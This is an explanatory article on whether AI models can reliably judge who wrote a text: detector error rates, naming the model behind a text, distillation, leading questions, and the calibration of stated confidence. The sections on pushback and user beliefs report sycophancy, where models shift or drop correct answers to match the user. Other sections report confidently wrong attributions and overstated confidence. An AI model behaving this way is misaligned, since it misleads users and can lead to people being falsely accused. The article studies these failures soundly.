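Carbon's "human" label is weaker evidence than its "AI" label. Carbon labeled about 2.7 percent of fully AI texts human, so it is roughly 37 times as likely to give that label to a human text as to a fully AI one. The ratio drops to about 5 when human texts are compared with human drafts that a model had edited.

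To count false accusations, researchers need texts that people certainly wrote, and the simplest way to be sure is to use old texts. Epoch AI, a research organization whose collection is one of the 24, took passages of blogs and fiction from copies that a web archive had saved before 2022, and used software to check each passage against its source. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any of them. But people writing today have spent years reading AI prose and may have picked up some of its habits, so an error rate from old texts could understate how often they would be falsely accused.

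News articles published after the models' release give some idea of how much that matters. Carbon flagged as AI 0.5 percent of the recent articles that Pangram labels human, and other leading models flagged up to 5 percent. If all of those flags were wrong, a "yes" from the worst of these models would have a likelihood ratio of only about 19. Pangram's labels can't show how many were wrong, because when a model correctly flags an AI article that Pangram missed, the flag counts as the model's mistake, and mistakes that Pangram and the model share aren't counted.

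The count of 9,687 also leaves out 2,002 human texts that the researchers didn't trust. They excluded everything that wasn't in English, because a machine might have translated it, along with web pages that had an AI summary attached or looked like translated spam. The published accuracy figures for the whole collection imply that Carbon flagged roughly 1.7 percent of the excluded texts and Sol roughly 5 percent. Those flags may often be correct. Still, an accuser who relies on Carbon's judgment of a Spanish essay can't quote an error rate of 0.01 percent, because nobody measured that rate on Spanish texts.

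Error rates also differ between models that share a product name. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model from July 2026, flagged 18 percent of all the human texts in the collection as AI-written, including the excluded ones. Carbon, another Gemini model, flagged 0.3 percent. A lecturer who uses Gemini may not know which model answered.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also lag behind. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, got both labels right 63 percent of the time. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labeled 14 percent of the sample's 229 fully human texts as AI, and it was less accurate on prose overall than the September version. An error rate measured on one version can be out of date a month later, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

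Two of the researchers work for companies with an interest in the results, Bradley Emi at Pangram and John Wieting at Google DeepMind. The central finding hardly helps Pangram, since it suggests that a general model can do the same job equally well for less money. At standard rates, judging 1,000 texts costs $27 with Sol and $376 with Pangram. The link to Google matters more for Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 and Sol on false positives, but that lead amounts to about nine texts. The Vals AI result came from a different group and different texts, which makes it hard to attribute the main finding to anyone's interest.

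### Edited prose and borrowed ideas

The leading models do less well when a person wrote the draft and a model edited it. On the full collection, Sol, Opus 5.5 and Carbon labeled the prose of these texts "AI" 81 to 83 percent of the time. ProseLens, a trained detector from the University of Maryland, did so 46 percent of the time.

Part of this shortfall comes from the benchmarks' strict rule that a text counts as AI if a model edited any of it. If a model changed 2 percent of the words in an essay, a detector might reasonably estimate that AI wrote 10 percent of it. Because that estimate is below 50 percent, it counts as an answer of "human" and is scored as wrong.

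Researchers can count a lightly edited abstract as AI text or as human work with some assistance, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* warns against comparing the two resulting rates as if they were ordinary errors. The paper's edited abstracts account for 1,307 texts in the large test, which counts their prose as AI. A detector that flags more edited drafts is worse for a university that allows language correction.

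One way around this is to ask about the ideas separately, because many rules depend less on who chose the words than on who did the thinking. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a Wall Street Journal op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller responded. The editor Paul Gigot defended the piece on the ground that the argument was Druckenmiller's own, which could be true even if Pangram was right about the prose.

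In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a detector that judges whether the ideas in a text came from a person or an AI. Their software first reduces the text to an outline that gives each passage's role and a short paraphrase of its content, so little of the original wording remains. They trained the detector on outlines of a million web pages, using Pangram's verdicts on the pages as labels. This works as long as the ideas and the words of most web pages come from the same source.

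The detectors IdeaLens and Pangram respond to different things. In a controlled experiment, models wrote texts from human plans of increasing detail. IdeaLens flagged 95 percent of the texts when the plan was thin and 7 percent when it was full, while Pangram still flagged 92 percent of the texts from full plans. When people wrote 50 stories from a model's plans, IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of them and Pangram 8 percent.

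IdeaLens also rated the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed as AI-generated. Rajendhran and colleagues say that this isn't direct evidence of how he wrote it. Their caution seems right, because someone with conventional opinions can arrive at the same outline a model would produce.

The same 50 stories make up the whole "AI ideas in human prose" category in the test of 72 models. Sol recognized the AI ideas in 36 of them (72 percent) and IdeaLens in 34 (68 percent). Since there are only 50 stories and all are short fiction, there is little evidence, despite the good averages, that a model can spot AI ideas in an essay a student wrote.

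Fable 5.2 estimated that AI supplied 90 percent of the ideas and 10 percent of the prose in one of these stories, about a lantern and a firefly. It cited the stock moral at the end as a sign of an AI plan and the phrase "mistook greatness with size" as a sign of a human writer. Models often treat explicit morals as signs of AI ideas, hedged assertions as signs of AI prose, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Different models mostly quote the same evidence for a given text but agree less about which piece was decisive. Readers can check these quotations, which most trained detectors don't provide, but the cues can be just as plausible when the verdict is wrong.

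### Naming the company

Desai and colleagues also had 34 models from 11 companies each write 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds. They then asked five models which model had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates.

| Model judging | Right company, texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Right company, texts by the other eight companies' models | Exact version, all texts |
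|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The top three rows are remarkable because every model in the study by Bai and colleagues failed at this task a year earlier, although that study supplied a list and used shorter texts. Sol and DeepSeek, in the bottom two rows, still tended to credit texts to famous companies, mostly answering "OpenAI" or "Anthropic".

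Whether Fable 5.2 would be right about a text in practice depends on where the text is likely to come from. If the three big companies' models wrote a share $q$ of the AI texts at hand, then

$$P(\text{right company})=0.998\,q+0.351\,(1-q)$$

In the test, $q$ was about 0.38, and Fable 5.2 was right 60 percent of the time. If 95 percent of the AI essays at a college came from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (an invented figure), it would be right about 97 percent of the time. Both the formula and the question assume that an AI wrote the text, and a model may well name a company when given a human essay.

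The judges give similar descriptions of each company's style. They report that GPT models hedge, note gaps in the evidence and often use aphorisms, that Claude is charitable to opposing views and ends quietly, with some dry wit, and that Gemini overuses adjectives and clichés and invents sources for its news articles. Some cues are typographical. Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks, GPT drops the comma before "and" in a list, and Claude puts spaces around its dashes. These are useful clues in raw output, but a copy editor or a word processor can easily remove them.

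Opus 5.5 named the exact version for about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models from 2026. Fable 5.2 named the exact version for one text out of 1,792. The judges usually named an older model from the same company. One would expect this if a model learns other models' styles from its training data, because little text labeled with the newest models' names has had time to appear on the web.

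The same pattern holds for people. Using nearly the same instructions, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 percent of some 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their writers' names had ever been public. With recent fiction, it identified every author with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but was right about only 4 percent of the stories by authors without a profile there. The model recognizes writers it has read, and most students accused of using AI have published little or nothing, so they can't expect a model to clear them by recognizing their writing.

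### Whether the judges recognize themselves

These results come close to testing self-recognition, but no judge was asked whether it had written a text. Fable 5.2, the best judge, also never judged its own text, because it was released after all 34 of the writer models.

GPT-6.1 Sol judged about 2,550 texts, including 75 it had written itself. It named the exact version for 0.1 percent of them, or three texts at most, so it failed to name itself as the writer of at least 72 of its own texts. Argon also judged some of its own texts. It attributed nearly all Google texts to Google, presumably including its own, but usually named an older model than the one that had written the text.

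Gemini's judgment that a Google model wrote a text therefore now carries some weight, but its judgment that the version answering wrote the text does not. The difference doesn't matter to most accusers, since a student who submitted text from last year's Gemini has broken the same rule as one who used the current version. It matters when a company wants to know which of its versions produced a harmful text, or when a user treats a model's failure to name itself as a denial. Sol's failure to name itself is almost no evidence about whether Sol wrote the text.

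### Why Kimi K3 passes for Claude

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon often misidentified models from companies outside the big three. They took Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for Claude, and they attributed most texts by Grok 4.7 (from Elon Musk's company xAI), Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. They are therefore less than twice as likely to answer "GPT" when GPT wrote the text as when Grok 4.7 did.

One explanation is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. The new model can pick up the other model's style along with its abilities. According to Desai and colleagues, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled Claude, and later said the same of Zhipu, which makes GLM, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. In April, Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. In September, US security agencies accused Alibaba and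 MiniMax of distilling GPT-5.

But a judge can also answer "Claude" because it doesn't know the real source and falls back on a famous name. Desai and colleagues conclude that this happened with most of the open-weight texts that the judges attributed to Claude. For example, Opus 5.5 attributed 88 percent of the texts by Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model, to Claude, although it found few of Claude's typical habits in them. If K2 hadn't learned from Claude and K3 had, the answer "Claude" would be about equally common for a distilled model and an undistilled one, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

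The judges' reasons are more informative than the names they gave. All three noted the same dry wit in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as in Claude's. Opus 5.5 also pointed to endings that return to the opening, and Argon to the spaced dashes. The judges found these habits far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. A general lean towards "Claude" would not explain this difference, because Opus 5.5 should then have found the habits in Kimi K2's texts as well.

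Fable 5.2 named Moonshot for 93 percent of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 percent of those by K2.6, but named Claude for K3. A change in Moonshot's training would explain the switch, but it would also make sense if Fable 5.2 had read plenty of text by the two older models and hardly any by K3.

### Statistical fingerprints

Counting words avoids the pull of famous names. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, compares texts by features such as how often they use common words. One standard measure is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows proposed in 2002:

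$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\right|$$

Here $z_i(A)$ is how many standard deviations text $A$'s use of word $i$ is above or below the average for a reference collection. Suppose $A$ uses "the" 1.0 above average and "but" 0.5 below, and $B$ uses them 0.8 above and 0.1 below. The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so Delta for these two words is their average, 0.3. Real comparisons use a hundred words or more. A small Delta means the two texts use the words at similar rates. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result.

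Desai and colleagues ran a stylometric analysis to check whether the judges were merely guessing names they knew. It showed the same shifts in style, even after they removed the dense style that recent models from different companies share. This is fairly good evidence that Kimi K3 writes more like Claude than earlier Kimi models did. Earlier researchers also trained classifiers that can tell a fixed set of models apart.

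Both methods need samples from every candidate, which an investigator can usually get by prompting the models. Neither can name a model that isn't on the list, so a classifier with ten candidates will pick one of the ten even if an eleventh wrote the text, much as Opus 5.5 picks Claude. But with the statistical methods, someone can add Kimi K3 to the list on the day it comes out and measure the error rate, whereas Opus 5.5 is limited to what its training data contained.

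A shared style doesn't show how a model acquired it. Moonshot could have collected millions of Claude's answers or trained on public web pages that contain a lot of Claude's prose, and the texts might look the same either way. The results also match the published accusations only loosely. MiniMax and Alibaba are accused of distilling both Claude and GPT-5, so a resemblance to either would have fitted. Their models wrote like GPT, with little or no trace of Claude. If the accusations are true, a company can distill Claude without leaving a style that these judges would notice.

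Some models name a competitor when asked what they are, as GLM-4.5 often did in the study by Bai and colleagues, and people sometimes offer this as a simpler kind of evidence. A model trained on Claude's answers might well do this, since some of those answers would contain "I'm Claude". But the web has many copied conversations with Claude and ChatGPT, and a model trained on them may continue "I'm" with a famous name for that reason alone. Whoever runs the model can also put a false name in the system prompt. The absence of such claims is even less informative, because a company that distills a competitor's model can delete every sentence containing the competitor's name before training, which is much easier than removing a style.

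A provenance record would be far better evidence than any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their logs for accounts that requested enormous numbers of answers, and Musk was in a position to know what xAI had done when he testified. An investigator can use style to decide where to start looking, and it could support a case that rests on logs or testimony. Opus 5.5's opinion that Claude wrote a text doesn't by itself even establish that the text came from Claude.

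## How leading questions and pressure change the answer

When Desai and colleagues asked about a text's prose, their prompt allowed for "a human, an AI language model, or both". A lecturer with a suspicion is more likely to type "I'm pretty sure ChatGPT wrote this. Did it?" If that wording makes a "yes" more likely regardless of who wrote the essay, the error rates from the neutral question don't apply to the answer the lecturer gets.

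A user can suggest an answer in at least four ways:

- A presupposition is something the question takes for granted. "Which sources did you use when you wrote this?" assumes that the model wrote the text.
- A stated belief is an opinion the user adds to the question, such as "I think you wrote this".
- Pushback follows an answer that the user doesn't accept, as in "Are you sure? Look again."
- A label comes with the text, for example a heading that reads "ChatGPT draft" or "Student essay".

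Even "Did an AI write this?" leans a little, because it names only one of the possible answers.

### What a leading question does to the evidence

A leading question needn't make a model worse at telling texts apart. It may only make the model readier to say "yes". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two effects. Suppose the model computes a score for how much a text resembles its own writing, and says "yes" when the score is above some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average score of its own texts and the average score of other texts. If both sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, then

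$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of the model's own texts for which it outputs "yes", and $F$ is the share of other texts for which it does. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1.

In an invented example, a neutral question gets a "yes" for 60 percent of the model's own texts and 20 percent of other texts. Sensitivity is then 0.25 + 0.84, or 1.09. A leading question raises the rate for the model's own texts to 90 percent. If sensitivity stays the same, the rate for other texts rises to about 57 percent. The last row of the table moves the threshold equally far in the other direction.

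| Question | "Yes" to own texts | "Yes" to other texts | Ratio of a "yes" (for the model) | Ratio of a "no" (for someone else) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you write this, or did someone else?" | 60% | 20% | 3 | 2 |
| "You wrote this, didn't you?" | 90% | 57% | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| "You didn't write this, did you?" | 22% | 3% | 7 | 1.2 |

If the probability that the model wrote the text was 10 percent beforehand, a "yes" to the neutral question raises it to 25 percent, but a "yes" to "You wrote this, didn't you?" raises it to only 15 percent. A "no" to the leading question is stronger evidence than a "no" to the neutral one, because the model gave it despite the suggestion. An answer to a leading question can therefore still be useful if the question is reported with it. If someone reports only that "ChatGPT said yes," others can't work out how strong the evidence is.

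Wording can also change sensitivity. A suggestion strong enough to get a "yes" for every text would bring the ratio down to 1. But Desai and colleagues found that asking GPT-6.1 Sol for observations before its verdict improved its judgments. Its accuracy about who had the ideas rose by more than 10 points on human drafts that a model had rewritten.

### Questions that name one answer

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models the same question in a positive and a negative form, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" A consistent model would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. In one case, a model answered "yes" when asked whether a reply about phishing emails gave usable guidance, and "yes" again when asked whether the reply avoided giving it. Each time it gave a reason that fitted its answer.

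GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 gave contradictory answers in slightly under 6 percent of cases. Two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B, did so in 60 percent or more, which is worse than answering at random. The Llama models leaned towards "yes" and the OpenAI models towards "no", but only by a point or two. None of the four tasks was about authorship. Average inconsistency varied by task, from 17 percent on grammar to 25 percent on harmful guidance, so the rate for "Did an AI write this?" could well be different.

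*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) found that Llama 2 13B and several Qwen models leaned towards "no" for human and AI texts alike. A model that always said "no" would clear every student if the question were "Did an AI write this?" and accuse every student if it were "Did a human write this?" In both cases the answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not be evidence of who wrote the text.

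The researchers switched these models to the question about a human writer. They also subtracted each model's average leaning, measured over 50 prompts, from its scores. Before these changes, Llama 2 13B scored a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text 36 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the setup. Afterwards, it did so about 81 percent of the time. The subtraction can't explain the gain, because taking the same amount off every score doesn't change their order. The new wording might explain it, but the researchers also fixed other parts of their setup, so the size of the wording's effect is unclear.

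Adding labeled examples to the prompt made most of the models perform worse. For GPT-4o-mini, the same measure fell from 85 to 72 percent on one collection and from 91 to 78 percent on the other. Pasting in a sample of known ChatGPT prose for comparison therefore may not help, at least with models of that generation.

In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) used a more complete design, writing questions that named either the right answer or a wrong one for problems with known answers from law, finance and medicine. Each yes-or-no question had a plain and a negated form, such as "Is this a consumer question?" and "This is not a consumer question, correct?" A model that always answers "yes" scores exactly 50 percent on such pairs. The nine open models averaged between 52 and 61 percent.

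No model answered every yes-or-no version of any problem correctly, but this is weak evidence of unreliability. There were about 63 versions per problem, and a model that was right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right only about half the time. The multiple-choice results are more informative because they include a neutral question, on which accuracy was between 55 and 62 percent. Mistral 7B's accuracy was 88 percent when the question named the right answer and 28 percent when it named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, the two figures were much closer, at 67 and 61 percent. Once a question named a wrong answer, adding a misleading reason for it made little difference. The nine models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, and the researchers didn't test closed models such as Claude or GPT on these questions.

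A formula in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, helps explain why wording changes some verdicts and leaves others alone:

$$P(\text{yes})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta\pm m}{s}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\theta$ is the model's leaning on the case, $m$ is the push from the wording, and a small $s$ means the model is decisive. With $m=2$ and $s=1$, the probability of a "yes" on a borderline case with $\theta=1$ is 95 percent with one wording and 27 percent with the opposite one. On a clear case with $\theta=6$, it is above 98 percent with both. If authorship judgments work similarly, a leading question would matter most for the texts that are hardest to judge, which probably include many of the disputed ones.

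### Questions that take the writer for granted

The best evidence on presuppositions from current models comes from a test designed for another purpose. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the human author of each of 1,559 recent peer reviews and to give their best answer even when unsure. Pangram labeled 770 of these reviews as AI-written. The models named the actual reviewer for only 1 to 4 percent of those 770, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 28 percent of the rest.

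A low score was expected because AI prose hides the reviewer's style. More interestingly, the models seldom declined to give a name. Claude Fable 5.2 named nobody for about 7 percent of documents, including those where Anthropic's system blocked the reply. So it presumably gave a wrong name for most of the 770, although it is very good at recognizing AI prose when a prompt offers that answer. An editor who asks "Which of our reviewers wrote this?" will probably get a name even if the true answer is "none of them". The researchers didn't ask the models a neutral question about the same reviews, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the question's presupposition and how much to the instruction to answer when unsure.

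A presupposition can also help when it is true. For 2,000 reviews from a 2020 conference, the researchers gave Fable 5.2 a public list of 3,672 reviewers and told it that the author was on the list. Its accuracy rose from 55 to 76 percent. But people missing from the list had written about 16 percent of the reviews, and for those every name on it was wrong. Similarly, a teacher who supplies a class list makes it easier for the model to pick the right student but rules out the answer that a parent or a chatbot wrote the essay.

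### What the user believes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the term in AI research to work by Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022, who attributed the behavior to training on human approval. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested models by asking them "Are you sure?" Batzner and colleagues object that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as flattering, and they suggest plainer terms such as "agreeableness bias". The name matters little in a dispute over an essay, because the model's answer shifts whatever the behavior is called.

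*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy in everyday advice as a reversal of the model's stance to match the user's. The researchers first ask a neutral question to find the model's usual stance on whether something is good or bad. They then ask again, with the user stating a preference for the opposite stance but giving no argument, and check whether the model takes the user's side. Since these topics have no right answer and the user has added no information, the researchers conclude that only sycophancy can explain a reversal.

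That conclusion is less secure for authorship. A lecturer who knows the student's earlier work may have good reason to suspect AI, and a careful colleague might reasonably give that suspicion some weight. But even a reasonable shift in the model's answer means the answer is no longer separate evidence. If a "yes" depends partly on the lecturer's suspicion, counting both would count the suspicion twice.

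Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested which ways of stating a belief most influence models' answers. They gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions with short, checkable answers, and added a right or wrong opinion in 21 wordings. Every model was more accurate with a right opinion than with none, and less accurate with a wrong one. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often.

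The strongest wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" With a wrong X, average accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.28. This may overstate sycophancy, because X is the literal answer to what "we" think. The next strongest wording attributed the opinion to an expert and still lowered accuracy by 0.16. "ChatGPT said that the answer is X" affected the models less than opinions from human or written sources did, and "I am not very sure" affected them least. Claims of expertise, authority and social pressure made surprisingly little difference. Opinions with those additions still changed answers, but accuracy within each group varied by at most 0.02 between wordings.

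These were quiz-style questions, and a model may already know the answers. It has no stored fact to rely on when it judges who wrote an unpublished essay, so it could be easier to sway. It could also be harder to sway if training has made it deny authorship whatever the user says.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

According to Seo and colleagues, Philippe Laban and colleagues showed in 2024 that asking "Are you sure?" can make models abandon correct answers. Batzner and colleagues point out that such tests don't separate sycophancy from ordinary instability, because a model might also have changed its answer if the user had just repeated the question.

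Users who suspect AI tend to push back only when the model answers "no". In the invented example, the neutral question gets a "no" for 40 percent of the model's own texts and 80 percent of other texts. If "Are you sure?" turns 30 percent of those denials into a "yes", regardless of who wrote the text, then a "no" followed by a "yes" happens for 12 percent of the model's own texts and 24 percent of other texts. This pair of answers is twice as likely if someone else wrote the text, the same ratio as for the first "no" alone, so the later "yes" adds no evidence.

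If the user reports only the last answer, nobody can tell an immediate "yes" from one given after pushback. With pushback, the final answer is "yes" for 72 percent of the model's own texts and 44 percent of the others, so the ratio between the two rates falls from 3 to about 1.6. The second answer would add information only if the model abandoned wrong denials more often than correct ones.

### Labels and dates

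Labels saying who wrote a text can change how a model judges it. Panickssery and colleagues showed models two labeled summaries and asked which was better. When the researchers swapped the labels on the one-sentence XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference and favored the summary wrongly labeled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the CNN highlights, or for Llama 2. Without labels, GPT-4 had preferred its own writing much more strongly on the CNN highlights than on XSUM, so the text may have outweighed the labels on the highlights.

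*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports a larger experiment based on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them. The researchers then asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better matched a given style. The table shows how often the people and models chose the AI passage.

| Labels | People | Models |
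|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's judgments by 13.7 points and models' judgments by 34.3. The effect was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and with labels that called the AI "award-winning", so the famous name on the human passages doesn't explain it. The models also judged the same feature of a passage as a strength or a weakness depending on the passage's label. Haverals and Martin tested the models between April and June 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

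In both experiments, the models judged quality after being told who the writers were, so the results don't establish that a model would repeat a false label when asked who wrote a text. But a model explains its verdicts on authorship largely by pointing to style. If a label changes how the model interprets a tidy ending or a precise detail, it could also change the verdict.

Labels also complicate second opinions. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when they didn't know the source, and much less when the researchers named a human or an AI as the source. A user who wants a second model to check the first should therefore show both only the text. The user should also leave out any detector's score. *Anchoring Bias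 in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared models that graded a text with and without information about earlier attempts and scores, and concluded that earlier scores compromise the grader's independence.

A date inside a text can work like a label, since ChatGPT can't have written an essay in 2015. In 9.5 percent of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date to argue that the text was older than language models. It sometimes made the same argument about human drafts that an AI had polished or rewritten. Its accuracy on the prose of those texts was 80 percent overall but only 35 percent when it used this argument.

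When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026, the verdicts of Opus 5.5, Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon changed no more than they did between two runs of the same prompt. It seems likelier that Opus 5.5 mentions the date when it has already found little sign of AI in the prose than that the date misled it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend on the dates. With the years changed, it switched 29 of 190 verdicts about ideas from human to AI, and one from AI to human. If a model's explanation includes "this text predates ChatGPT", the date is worth checking and the verdict deserves less weight than usual.

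### What a proper test would look like

To measure how much a suggestion matters for authorship, researchers would have to cross the true author with the suggested answer. They would take texts of known origin by the model itself, by other models and by people, and put each text to the model in fresh conversations under every condition:

| True writer | No suggestion | "You wrote this" | "Someone else wrote this" |
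|---|---|---|---|
| The model | share of "yes" | share of "yes" | share of "yes" |
| Another model | share of "yes" | share of "yes" | share of "yes" |
| A person | share of "yes" | share of "yes" | share of "yes" |

The columns give a likelihood ratio for each wording and each alternative, and the formula for $d'$ shows whether a suggestion changed the model's threshold or its sensitivity. A researcher who tested only the model's own texts couldn't distinguish these effects. Telling the model "You wrote this" would seem to improve its accuracy in that study, but would seem to worsen it in a study that used only human texts.

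The neutral question should name both answers. *READER* (2026), a paper on detectors that explain their reasoning, uses a prompt that asks whether a text is "AI-generated or human-written". Half of the trials should reverse that order, since order alone can sway a model. Researchers should make a separate version of the table for the question "Did an AI write this?" and for each of presuppositions, beliefs, pushback and labels. For pushback, they should challenge right and wrong answers equally often and compare the results with those from simply asking again.

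As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of this kind on current models. The models' answers held steady when the dates changed, which is encouraging, but a changed year is a much weaker hint than a user stating the answer.

The test would also have to be large. If a leading question lowered Carbon's threshold by one standard deviation, as in the invented example, Carbon would catch 99 percent of AI prose instead of 92, but it would also wrongly flag roughly 0.4 percent of human texts instead of 0.01. Its ratio would drop from around 9,000 to about 270. The exact figures assume that the bell curves hold far out in their tails, which is doubtful. Still, a study with 200 human texts would most likely produce one false flag or none under either wording, and researchers might conclude that the wording made no difference. With 10,000 human texts, there would be about one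 false flag under the neutral question and nearly 40 under the leading one.

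## What a stated confidence is worth

A lecturer who gets a "yes" to a neutral question may then ask how sure the model is. The lecturer can treat a reply of "about 90 percent" as the probability that AI wrote the essay, without using likelihood ratios or base rates, only if the model has been right about 90 percent of the time when it gave that figure for similar texts.

### Calibration and ranking

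If a model is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give true cases higher numbers than false ones. A model can have either without the other. If one essay in ten at a university is AI-written, a program that answers "10 percent" for every essay is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the AI-written essays from the rest.

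The Brier score is sensitive to both. For each text, it takes the difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the truth $y_i$ (1 if AI wrote the text, 0 if a person did), squares it, and averages the results:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Suppose AI wrote essays A and B, and a student wrote essay C.

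| Invented model | A (AI) | B (AI) | C (student) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number every time | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.22 |
| Always very sure | 99% | 98% | 97% | 0.31 |
| Varied numbers | 90% | 60% | 30% | 0.09 |

The first model is calibrated, because two-thirds of the essays are AI-written, but it can't tell which ones. The second ranks all three essays correctly and still scores worst, because it rates the student's essay as almost certainly AI-written. A researcher could fix the second model by lowering its numbers, since their order is right, but that kind of adjustment wouldn't help the first.

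### A written number and a token probability

When a model writes "90 percent", it generates those words token by token, like the rest of its reply. The probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token is a separate number, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. A model could give "Yes" a probability of 60 percent and then write that it is 95 percent sure.

An influential early study of such probabilities was *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They showed models a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probability of "True". A model with 52 billion parameters was quite well calibrated on this task. Models that had gone through post-training with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment, setting the "temperature" to 2.5, largely fixed this on three evaluations.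 For a choice between two answers, that means dividing the logarithm of the odds by 2.5:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{2.5}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The adjustment lowers a probability of 99 percent to 86 percent, and one of 90 percent to 71 percent. It improves calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged, because the order of the answers stays the same.

Someone using a chatbot can judge its confidence only from the number it writes and signs such as hedging or a refusal. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that different signals of confidence are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its written confidence isn't, or the reverse.

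In small models, stated confidence is often nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same clustering near the top of the scale. Its researchers estimated accuracy from the models' activations and steered the stated confidence to match, which lowered the calibration error in every model they evaluated. The models contained usable information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

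That doesn't settle whether written confidence or token probability is the better signal in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies that disagree, and shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are identical. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared them in seven models on exam questions and found them about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages, however, written confidence differed from accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, and token probability by 43. All of this research is about questions with known answers, so it is only indirect evidence about judgments of who wrote a text.

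### A share is not a confidence

When Desai and colleagues had models judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text, they asked for the share of the text that AI produced, not the model's confidence. A model that is certain AI wrote one paragraph in ten should therefore answer 0.1.

The researchers published error rates for the chat models on this task, but no calibration curve. They did publish one for the trained detector Pangram, which was rarely wrong when it classified a text as AI-written. A lecturer can't assume the same of Claude or Gemini.

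The shares rank texts well. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 91.8 percent of AI prose and flagged 0.01 percent of the trusted human texts. With a cutoff low enough to flag up to 1 percent of the human texts, it catches 94.6 percent of the AI prose. The range between the two cutoffs contains 2.8 percent of the AI texts and up to 1 percent of the human ones. If it contains the full 1 percent of human texts, a share in that range has a likelihood ratio of only about 3, compared with around 9,000 for a share of at least 0.5. So a share just below half is a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence that AI wrote the text.

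### Confidence in a name

Desai and colleagues did ask for a confidence when models had to name the AI model or the person behind a text.

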